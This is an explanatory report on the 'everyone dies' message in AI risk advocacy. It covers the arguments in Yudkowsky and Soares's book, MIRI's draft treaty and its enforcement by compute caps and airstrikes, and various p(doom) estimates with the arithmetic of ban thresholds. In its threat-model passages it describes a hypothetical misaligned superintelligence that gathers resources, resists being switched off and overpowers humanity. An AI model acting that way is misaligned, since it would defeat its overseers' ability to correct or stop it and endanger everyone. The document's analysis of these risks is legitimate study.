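# The "everyone will die" message in AI risk advocacy and whether it can persuade people who doubt its premise

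## The claim, who makes it and how sure they are

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies say they want to build machines that can do anything a human mind can do, and some want to go on to build machines that do it far better. Many researchers worry that such machines could cause human extinction. Most of them describe extinction as a risk, but a smaller group says it will happen if the work continues as it is going now, and asks governments to stop the work everywhere. The fullest popular statement of that view is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for offering many parables and little evidence, but grants that it is the closest thing to a canonical case.

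Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within three years he had come to think that getting such an AI to share human values would be a serious problem, and MIRI turned most of its research to that problem. Around 2020 its leaders lost confidence that the research would succeed in time. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since survival was out of reach. In 2023, with ChatGPT in the news, MIRI shifted much of its effort to addressing politicians and the general public. Soares, who worked at Microsoft and Google before joining MIRI,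 is now its president.

### What the sentence claims

Yudkowsky and Soares's whole book depends on the claim that if any company or group, anywhere, builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add at once that they mean this literally.

*Superintelligence* here means AI that is better than humans at essentially every mental task. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. *The Problem*, MIRI's long statement of its case, also includes economic, scientific and military ability in the definition. *Alignment* means making an AI system actually pursue the goals its makers intend, which is a stricter test than good behaviour. MIRI's researchers point out that a system can give all the approved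 answers in an ethics exam without having the values those answers express.

People who know only the title tend to miss important qualifications in the sentence. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out human survival if somebody builds a superintelligence soon, by present methods. They are not talking about the chatbots of 2025, and they give no date. They also don't claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible. MIRI's researchers expect that ways to build one exist in principle, though they could easily see the search taking several generations of researchers. This report calls the conditional claim the *extinction premise*, and public communication that leads with it the *extinction message*.

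The case for the premise starts from how engineers make these systems. They run an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers against trillions of words of text, rather than writing the AI line by line, and keep the result if it works. No one can read the numbers and tell how the system will act in a new situation, so a company can train a system to behave well without knowing what it is aiming at. ("Aiming" implies no feelings here. It is meant in the sense that a chess program guards its queen and plays to win.) Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left offspring but produced people who crave ice cream and use contraception. A superintelligence with a comparably stray goal could be dangerous without hating anyone, because gaining resources and not being switched off help with almost any goal, and people are in the way of both. MIRI compares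 people's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if humanity resisted, it would fare like a cavalry regiment of 1825 against a modern army, because its opponent would think thousands of times faster and invent weapons that nobody had foreseen. Engineers can safely test only systems too weak to take over, and must then hope that the results hold for one that is strong enough. UnHerd's review of the book likens this to rocketry, where laboratory tests never quite match a launch and about 30 percent of new rocket types explode on their first flight. Rocket engineers can build another rocket after a failure, but there may be no second try with a superintelligence.

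### Premise, policy and message

A campaign page on the book's website, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, recruits people for a demonstration in Washington. The campaigners follow the book's title with "so" and an instruction not to build superintelligence, then repeat the central sentence word for word as their reason for wanting an international treaty. Their message combines a factual claim about what superintelligence would do, a demand for an enforced worldwide ban, and a decision to open with everybody's death when addressing the public.

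In an earlier article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that a request as large as his can succeed only if policymakers realise that their own children will otherwise die. On that view, the policy depends on telling policymakers that everyone will otherwise die, which is honest only if the premise is true.

Other people accept some parts of the message but not others. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has argued with Yudkowsky for years and agrees with about half of what he says, reviewed the book for The Argument under the title *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. She accepts that if anyone built the thing Yudkowsky and Soares describe, everybody would die, but she bets that nobody will manage to build it. She guesses that the current projects will produce systems that are superintelligent in some respects and nowhere near it in general. She thinks it's outrageous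 that companies are trying, but doubts that the world will agree to stop without proof that the danger is real and close. If she were running for president, her message would be that "no company has the right to hand over humanity's future to AIs."

Some people who are less sure of the claim still take the book or its proposals seriously. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, supplied a blurb for Yudkowsky and Soares's website in which he doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but thinks their policy proposals deserve serious consideration. That falls short of an endorsement, and blurbs tend to be polite. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, does not share Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence and puts his own effort into much milder requests, but he would be comfortable recommending the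 book to ordinary people as an introduction. A person can also accept the premise without relying on the book's reasons for it. In *The statement IABIED is true*, whose title abbreviates the book's, a sympathetic reader argues that the slogan would still hold if more than 95 percent of the specific arguments failed, because humanity would have to solve many hard problems at once and in a hurry.

### How sure they are

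People in this debate often state their belief as *p(doom)*, the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The word "comparable" is vague. PauseAI, a group campaigning for a halt to AI development, maintains a *List of p(doom) values* and warns there that speakers use different definitions and often leave out the period they have in mind.

The figures below all come from people who take the danger seriously. The 2.6 percent figure is from a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and explains his reasons in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*.

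| Who | Stated figure | Probability of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | That the journalist Kevin Roose, to whom he was speaking, would die at the hands of AI (Kraus) |
| Soares | Above 95% | That superintelligence kills everyone, as he told a journalist in 2025 |
| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90% | Human extinction, if governments make no aggressive response soon (MIRI) |
| Scott Alexander | Below 25% | "p(doom)", which he does not define (Astral Codex Ten) |
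| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | That misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone (*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*) |
| Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, self-described AI optimists | About 1% | A catastrophic takeover by AI (UnHerd) |

MIRI's website still carried the 90 percent figure in July 2026, so the institute has not softened its position since the book came out. The figure applies only if governments fail to act, a condition that is easy to overlook, and MIRI publishes it to get them to act. Kraus reports Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent without this condition, which suggests that it reflects his doubt that governments will act as well as his view of the technology.

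The post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* makes a good case for separating the question of how likely doom is if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present techniques from the question of how likely doom is, all things considered. The extinction premise concerns only the first. The two answers can be far apart. Piper, for example, grants the premise but expects that nobody will build superintelligence under those conditions. A researcher could also reject the premise and still worry a great deal about other routes to disaster.

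That is roughly where Bentham's Bulldog stands. His 2.6 percent covers only misaligned AI, and it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of the world. He puts the chance that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps 8 percent, so quoting only the first figure leaves out the larger risk. Other people's estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has spoken of a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, of a more than 50 percent chance of "the existential threat". MIRI's researchers quote both remarks. The two are compatible if the second covers a longer period or a wider range of outcomes, but it isn't clear from the remarks whether it does.

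Second-hand figures need care. Bentham's Bulldog lists Alexander's estimate as one in three, but Alexander calls himself a "boring moderate" and puts it below one in four.

Some people also doubt that the numbers measure anything. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes them as the best guesses that experts fall back on when evidence is missing, possibly the best information available but not the only thing a policymaker can ask for. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, written by two sceptics, calls such forecasts highly misleading. Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) too, and would rather ask people what policy they think would be just enough to prevent extinction. It seems fair to read the table as a rough ranking of how alarmed these people are, though the decimal places carry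 no information.

The ordering reflects real disagreements about how AI will develop. Kraus reduces them to how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what happens in the years before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog disagrees with MIRI on the first, since he thinks today's training methods, which reward a system for responses that people like, have decent odds of producing something safe. Alexander disagrees more about speed. He imagines many competing systems that improve over years, leaving time to notice warning signs, whereas he takes Yudkowsky and Soares to imagine a single system that goes from harmless to lethal before anyone notices. He has argued with them about this and says he still does not understand why they believe it.

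All of these people are worried. Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimate is less than a thirtieth of MIRI's, compares the world to a passenger in a car driven by a ten-year-old, and he encourages readers to take jobs in alignment research. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, praised him for being more serious than sceptics usually are. Most of the public, unlike these people, has neither read the arguments nor settled on an estimate. Piper thinks ordinary people are calmer than Yudkowsky because they do not really believe anyone can or will build a superintelligence, so they hardly consider what it would do. UnHerd's reviewer suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are too confident, but thinks their demand for a global ban is no overreaction "if you accept the premise". That leaves open how the message can affect listeners who do not accept it.

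## How the claim leads to a worldwide ban

The reviewer's "if" asks readers to accept more than it seems to. The extinction premise doesn't settle whether anybody will build a superintelligence, or whether governments could prevent it at a price worth paying. Yudkowsky and Soares have answers to those questions too, and their demand for a worldwide ban depends on all of them. Their argument has five premises:

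1. A superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.
2. Somebody will build one that way unless governments stop the work.
3. A halt succeeds only if it holds everywhere, because a system built in any country would kill people in all of them.
4. Governments can achieve such a halt and enforce it.
5. The halt would cost less than the loss it prevents.

The conclusion is that governments should halt the work everywhere.

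An argument is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if those premises are false. "All fish have gills, whales are fish, so whales have gills" is valid. It isn't *sound*, because a sound argument also needs true premises, and whales are mammals, not fish.

The argument for the ban is valid. Suppose all five premises are true. If governments do nothing, somebody builds a superintelligence and everyone dies. If only some governments act, somebody builds it in another country and everyone still dies. A worldwide halt would prevent that, governments are able to bring one about, and people would lose less from the halt than from the disaster. To conclude that governments should impose the ban, the argument also needs the principle that they ought to prevent a disaster when they can do so at a smaller loss than the disaster would bring. Few people would dispute that principle.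 Anyone who opposes the ban therefore has to find a false premise, which could be one other than the premise about extinction.

The claim that somebody will build a superintelligence (premise 2) also assumes that engineers will not learn to align one first. Yudkowsky sees no serious prospect of their doing so in time, and he does not expect the companies to stop by themselves. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory he runs, Google would replace him. If Google itself gave up, its researchers would leave for other companies. This account of the industry's incentives is believable, but it shows only that people will keep trying to build a superintelligence. Piper grants the extinction premise but doubts that they will succeed, so she does not accept premise 2.

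### The 2023 article

Yudkowsky presented the policy to a mass audience in TIME on 29 March 2023. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He thought the pause would be better than nothing, but he didn't sign the letter. He estimated that learning to make superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years.

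He asked instead for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful AI systems. Governments and armies would get no exemption. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computing) and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

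Yudkowsky argued that if a country outside the agreement built a computing cluster, the agreement's members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI is a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

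Many people took that last part as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later Yudkowsky explained that he meant the risk that a nuclear-armed country would retaliate if the allies destroyed its datacenter with conventional weapons. He supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He ranks AI as a greater danger than nuclear war, which makes sense only to someone who accepts the extinction premise, since a nuclear war would presumably leave survivors.

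### The book's treaty

The proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, two and a half years later, is more detailed. Leading countries would sign a treaty against further AI progress, and anybody who assembled a large number of GPUs would have to admit inspectors. According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, the book would let people own no more than eight of the most advanced chips without supervision. Governments would outlaw research that makes powerful AI easier to train. A coalition would use sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, conventional airstrikes against states that defied the ban, even under threat of nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these measures to last for decades. According to Astral Codex Ten, they are vague about how to use that time, beyond hinting that humanity might enhance some people's intelligence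 and put them to work on AI safety.

MIRI's researchers have written out what such a treaty could look like in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website. Its main provisions are two numerical limits. The draft forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site, which is twice the book's figure. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect hardly any private individuals.

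The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training runs. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster permitted without monitoring, can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10²² operations, the largest that doesn't have to be reported, takes about a week, and a run of 10²⁴ would take two years. A group with such a cluster could therefore reach the forbidden scale only very slowly, at least while chips and algorithms stay as they are.

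States would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared sites. A new international agency would monitor those sites and could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours. Whistleblowers would get asylum. If a state or company seemed to be working towards superintelligence, other states would normally have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they used force. They could then seize, sabotage or bomb the hardware, even if it belonged to a country that had never signed. They could not annex territory or overthrow the country's government, and they would have to stop once the danger had passed.

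Most of these provisions have a precedent in arms control. MIRI's drafters modeled the agency's structure on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its inspections of suspected sites on the convention itself. Their precedent for the cap on training runs is a 1974 treaty that limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Their precedents for routine monitoring include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks more than 700 declared nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries.

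Alexander thinks the plan is roughly proportionate to Yudkowsky and Soares's assumptions. He writes that if someone believes, as they do, that datacenters are more dangerous than nuclear weapons, borrowing the playbook for nuclear weapons "makes total sense". He has more doubts about how anybody would get such a treaty signed.

### Why Yudkowsky names the airstrikes

Alexander would also have put less emphasis on the bombing, because critics enjoy quoting that part. Every arms-control regime includes some threat of force, and he would have said only that this one would follow standard practice.

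Yudkowsky has several reasons for being explicit about enforcement. The first he gave, in an addendum to the TIME article, is that he wanted to be honest about the force his treaty would require. He argues that laws and treaties rest on force, and he learned from George Orwell that vague language lets brutal policies win support without anyone having to justify the harm they do. He says his frankness should help opponents argue that the treaty isn't worth the force it requires. In 2026 he added that states leave some treaties unenforced, but that this one must be enforced. He expected that if he had kept quiet about enforcement, the same critics would have called him naive for forgetting it.

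Yudkowsky also thinks that clear threats prevent wars. He cites one historical view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic warnings as weakness, and that Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake about Kuwait in 1990. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he applies this to North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored datacenter, he would have diplomats tell its leaders that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer a strike with nuclear weapons, since its leaders probably know how that would end for them, but he would have the allies strike despite the risk.

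The argument from deterrence is good advice for governments that have a treaty to defend, but it gives less support to a magazine article published when no such treaty existed and no government was about to threaten anyone. The argument from honesty does apply to the article, regardless of how the sentence affected its reception.

### Whether a halt has to hold everywhere

Yudkowsky uses the example of Iceland to argue that a halt must be worldwide (premise 3). If Iceland were the only country that allowed AI datacenters, companies could build a superintelligence there, and it would kill people in cities that had banned datacenters just as surely. He contrasts this with coal, where a state that blocks one power station leaves the world a little cooler. Closing down five percent of AI research, he argues, would give everybody slightly longer to live but would not save five percent of them.

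Other campaigners for a ban reason the same way. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues against a US-only ban on new datacenters because Chinese companies such as Alibaba are also openly pursuing superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, welcomes national legislation but wants an international policy attached to it. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would prohibit superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the country to press for an international agreement.

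Anyone who accepts the extinction premise should find it hard to resist the argument that a ban must be worldwide, but the argument is easy to overstate. A partial halt can't permanently prevent superintelligence, but national measures may still be useful because they could delay it, giving people time to do research or get more countries to join. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a limited halt can help when he called the six-month pause an improvement.

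The proposed ban would apply everywhere, but it would not need every country's consent. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that a plan requiring every country to sign would be impossible, and that he was relying on a coalition willing to impose the ban on the rest. David Abecassis, who works on the draft agreement at MIRI, likewise presents it as a defensive military alliance of former rivals against a common threat. Under this approach, a single country could not block the ban by refusing to sign, but the plan would depend more on force, which affects whether governments could carry it out and what its drawbacks would be.

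### Whether governments could agree on a ban and enforce it

The engineering side of premise 4 is fairly strong. Training a leading AI system in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* explains why a state would struggle to acquire or hide that many. Only a few firms can make the chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. They depend on a 200-ton machine that only ASML in the Netherlands makes, and a country would probably need more than ten years to build its own supply chain. A large datacenter uses as much electricity as a small city and gives off heat that satellites can detect.

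A government that put the chips inside a mountain would still have to power them. The researchers give the example of Cheyenne Mountain, the American military bunker in Colorado, whose diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips. Running that many continuously would take roughly one tanker of fuel a day, and running 200,000 would take twenty.

All of this assumes the algorithms of 2025. MIRI's researchers concede that if research continues, smaller and smaller clusters will become dangerous, and that AI systems able to do AI research would be easy to copy and might need little hardware to run. They say that control gets harder every month and may eventually become impossible. Nobody knows when that would happen, so a reader in late 2026 can't assume that an assessment of the feasibility of a ban made in the summer of 2025 still holds.

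Getting governments to agree is the larger difficulty. Alexander doesn't doubt that the major powers could run an arms-control regime once they all wanted one, but he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares spend too little time on how to make them want it. In the book's last chapter, they ask officials to signal that they are open to a treaty, so that no country fears stopping alone, and ask everyone else to engage in ordinary politics.

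Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller answer on the book's website, under the title *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* They argue that nations would not reject one if they understood the threat. North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders don't want to die. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power, and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, might take the gamble. They think those odds are badly wrong, but a leader acts on the odds as he sees them. So a treaty can hold among willing members only if the leaders of the most powerful countries believe the extinction premise, and believe it more firmly than many experts on AI risk do.

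Past arms treaties give some reason to think a worldwide ban is possible. MIRI points out that the naval powers agreed in 1922 to scrap dozens of their largest warships, and that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to limits that required each to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. These rivals agreed to give up weapons they already had, which is a much bigger concession than agreeing not to build new ones.

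The latest attempt to restrict a military use of AI failed to produce binding rules. In November 2026, more than 120 countries met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Nearly 100 of them pushed for binding rules soon, but arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The forum requires unanimity, so the objectors prevailed. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the delegates settled for two more years of talks, which one campaigner said had already gone on for fourteen.

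That is only indirect evidence about superintelligence, because an autonomous drone is useful to the army that owns it and doesn't threaten to kill everyone in that army's country, and because a coalition of great powers would not need unanimity. But it suggests what will happen if governments see superintelligence as they see drones. Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, concedes in Persuasion that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation, though he adds that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation.

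Advocates of a ban have had modest expectations of getting one. MIRI's researchers describe their draft treaty as a text for a world whose leaders have already recognised the danger, and don't predict that anyone will pass it soon. Yudkowsky went further in 2023, writing that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal and that he expected everyone to die. This is consistent with the argument for a ban, which requires that governments be able to impose a halt, not that they will. But it shows that a person can be certain of the extinction premise and still think a ban unlikely.

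The remaining doubt is whether states would enforce the ban. Yudkowsky cites Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and he and Soares cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes use force to keep a technology from a rival. But neither target had nuclear weapons, so the cases offer little evidence about whether anyone would bomb North Korea. The strike on Iran is also a weaker example of limited force now. Whether or not it contributed to later fighting, it did not settle the conflict, and by November 2026 Mother Jones was describing a US–Israeli war against Iran.

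Under its 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran kept its working enrichment centrifuges at two sites, and Israel and the United States struck both in 2025. MIRI's drafters say one advantage of gathering chips in declared places is that they would be easier to destroy if a state broke the treaty. A government that distrusts the other members could reasonably see that as a reason not to sign.

### What a ban would cost

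The most common objection to premise 5 is that only a tyranny could enforce such a ban. Reason's reviewer calls the book's proposals "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and thinks they would put the world on a permanent wartime footing and deprive it of a technology that already improves health and productivity. People who expect AI to cure diseases would also object that patients would die waiting for those cures.

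Yudkowsky replies that in the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb and prevent a nuclear war. Governments slowed the spread of the bomb without one, and ordinary people never had to take daily orders from the IAEA. He argues that a rule against smuggling chips and building a superintelligence in an illegal datacenter would likewise add very little to what nearly everybody is already forbidden to do. On the book's website, *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* adds that governments already ban chemical weapons, and that this ban would bind the governments too.

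Alexander defends chip controls in similar terms in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). He compares them to the American rules for the sedative Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspection. Those rules annoy doctors and patients but have not produced a dictatorship. He acknowledges drawbacks, including a ban on new open-weight models, the AI systems that anyone can download and run. But Plan A, the scheme he defends, is milder than the book's. The United States and China would track chips and let AI advance slowly under a shared limit.

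These replies work well for hardware, because few people own a datacenter and inspectors can find one without entering anybody's home. They work less well for research. An improved algorithm may take up only a few pages, and a state has to control what people publish and which experiments they run on their computers to suppress it. MIRI's researchers estimate that only hundreds or a few thousand people now have the skills to make such improvements, and they think most of those people would obey a law. They also note that the world has tens of millions of software engineers. If even a few of them kept making progress in secret, states would have to lower the limit on chips over the decades until it covered computers that ordinary people own. The researchers acknowledge that plans which start later would restrict personal freedom more.

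The nuclear comparison has another weakness. MIRI's drafters note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. Four failures in half a century may be a decent record for a non-proliferation regime, but a ban on superintelligence can't allow even one. The history therefore shows that states can restrain a technology without tyranny, but with a lower standard of success than this ban requires. Chips may be easier to control than uranium because few companies can make them. If they aren't, meeting the higher standard would require closer surveillance or a greater readiness to strike. Yudkowsky's reply defeats the claim that a ban *must* bring tyranny, but it is still fair to worry that a ban that failed to stop everyone would gradually become tyrannical.

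Someone who is certain that everyone will die without a ban should accept almost any harm from a ban that works, including some loss of liberty and some risk of war. With nothing to lose, they might also think a ban worth trying even if it had a poor chance of success. Whether a lower probability of extinction would justify the same harms is a separate question.

Someone can accept the extinction premise completely and still have reason not to campaign for a worldwide ban. Suppose she is convinced that superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone. She gives a worldwide treaty a 1% chance of coming about in time, and gives a crash programme of alignment research, which might replace those methods, a 5% chance of succeeding. These numbers are invented, and Yudkowsky would dispute the second, but if she believes them and can devote her career to only one of the two, she should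 choose the research.

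## What follows if you only partly believe it

After TIME published Yudkowsky's article in 2023, readers argued about it on LessWrong, an online forum where people had discussed the dangers of AI for years. One commenter, who put the risk at about 1 percent, thought the dispute was "ultimately a question of probabilities". The commenter wrote that at a 1 percent risk nearly everybody would agree that Yudkowsky's proposals are deranged, while at 50 percent or more everybody would join the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

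In the replies, two readers drew opposite conclusions from the same 1 percent risk. One pointed out that 1 percent of 8 billion people is 80 million, and thought that was enough to justify several decades of safety research. The other would say "full speed ahead!" at 1 percent. The original commenter also worried that restrictions on AI would delay life-extending treatments, leading to hundreds of millions of avoidable deaths. The commenter wrote that people who shared this worry would need either convincing that the risk was closer to 50 percent or a large "bribe". The suggested bribe was far more money for research into longer lives.

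### Where the threshold lies

An example with invented numbers shows how the probability of extinction combines with the harms and benefits of a ban. Suppose a worldwide ban would halve the risk of extinction for the 8 billion people now alive, whatever that risk is, but enforcing it carries a 2 percent chance of a war that kills 2 billion people.

Multiplying the number of lives in each outcome by its probability gives the number of lives a policy saves or loses on average. If *p* is the probability of extinction without a ban, the ban saves ½ × *p* × 8 billion lives on average, or 4 billion × *p*. The war kills 0.02 × 2 billion people on average, or 40 million. The ban therefore saves more lives than it loses on average if *p* is greater than 40 million ÷ 4 billion, which is 1 percent.

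If the ban also prevents AI from developing medicines that would have saved 400 million people, its death toll rises to 440 million and the threshold rises to 11 percent.

| p(doom) without a ban | Lives the ban saves, on average | Net gain if war is the only cost | Net gain if lost medicine also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 million | 0 | −400 million |
| 2.6% | 104 million | +64 million | −336 million |
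| 11% | 440 million | +400 million | 0 |
| 25% | 1 billion | +960 million | +560 million |
| 90% | 3.6 billion | +3.56 billion | +3.16 billion |

Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk at 2.6 percent, and Alexander puts it below 25 percent. If war were the only drawback of this imaginary ban, a person at either figure should support it. If the ban also meant losing medical advances, the person at 25 percent should still support it, but the person at 2.6 percent should oppose it. Two people who both put the risk at 2.6 percent could also disagree about the ban if only one of them expected AI to cure many diseases.

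So supporting a ban doesn't require a p(doom) anywhere near MIRI's 90 percent, provided the ban works fairly well and its downsides are moderate. If other countries cheated so much that the ban removed only a tenth of the risk, the thresholds would rise from 1 and 11 percent to 5 and 55 percent. If the ban still halved the risk but the chance of war were 20 percent, the thresholds would be 10 and 20 percent. Someone who thinks the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed would probably start a nuclear war needs a much higher p(doom) to support them than someone who thinks the threat alone would be enough.

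The example counts all 400 million patients as victims of the ban, although AI medicine can't help them if AI has killed them. This simplification matters most to pessimists. Correcting it lowers the 11 percent threshold only to 10 percent, but lowers the 55 percent threshold to 37 percent. The example also counts only deaths, so it leaves out the loss of liberty that Reason's reviewer feared.

Some people think the benefits of superintelligence could be far larger than 400 million lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, the world loses 400 million people in about six and a half years. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it, and he answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by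 saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, it kills everyone at once. Building it raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of it going well, multiplied by 1,400, is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If the medicine it develops adds only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 percent. Two people who both put the risk at 50 percent could therefore disagree about building superintelligence because they expect its medicine to add different numbers of years.

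This model compares only building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also calculates how long it would be worth waiting if safety research reduced the risk by a tenth each year. The best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 percent. Nine years is a serious pause, but shorter than the decades Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

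The 97 percent figure shouldn't carry much weight as moral advice. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97 percent of humanity today to give the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. The figure also leaves out everyone not yet born. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objects to counting only people alive today and finds it uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Bostrom says he is setting future generations aside, and cites his 2003 paper, which found that very long delays can be worthwhile for their sake. Counting future generations would lower the threshold for a ban, perhaps by a lot.

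### Multiplying the stages

Bentham's Bulldog gets his 2.6 percent by dividing the road to disaster into five stages. He estimates how likely each is, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened:

1. Somebody builds superintelligent AI agents (90 percent).
2. Ordinary training fails to align them (30 percent).
3. More sophisticated methods fail too (30 percent).
4. No frightening near miss makes people shut the work down in time (40 percent).
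5. The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80 percent).

Multiplying these gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. He points out that much gloomier estimates also fall short of certainty. Someone who gives every stage a 90 percent chance ends up at 59 percent overall, and 80 percent per stage gives about a third. Reaching 95 percent overall would require being about 99 percent sure of each stage.

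He still calls a risk of that size insane, and he thinks his readers are much more likely to die because of a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident. He objects to near-certainty mainly because it leads people to conclude that only a ban is worth attempting, which he thinks is the wrong strategy. He would put much more effort into alignment research and other ways of reducing the risk.

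Yudkowsky objected to this kind of calculation long before the book came out, calling it the multiple stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he contributed to, explains it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each, and so at most about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent.

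Arbital concedes that the low figure given in 2015 may have been reasonable. The mistake was more likely in the estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has won four times is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chances in the fifth and sixth stages should be better than they looked at the start. People find it hard to adjust their estimates that far when they only imagine the earlier wins. They also tend to overlook other routes to the same outcome and to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. Anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can exploit these tendencies by adding stages.

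Yudkowsky concluded that people should avoid the method altogether. His other example of the fallacy was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that doctors will one day revive people whose bodies were frozen after death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability depend on the earlier stages, as the method requires. He added that people often use the same method to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the final number directly. But he agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, and thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

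Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denies committing it, since he made each estimate depend on the earlier stages. Harms thinks this isn't enough, because ordinary training has already failed by the third stage, yet some of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism there are more training of much the same kind. Harms also thinks the five stages omit other ways AI could end in disaster, such as a group deliberately using it to kill people.

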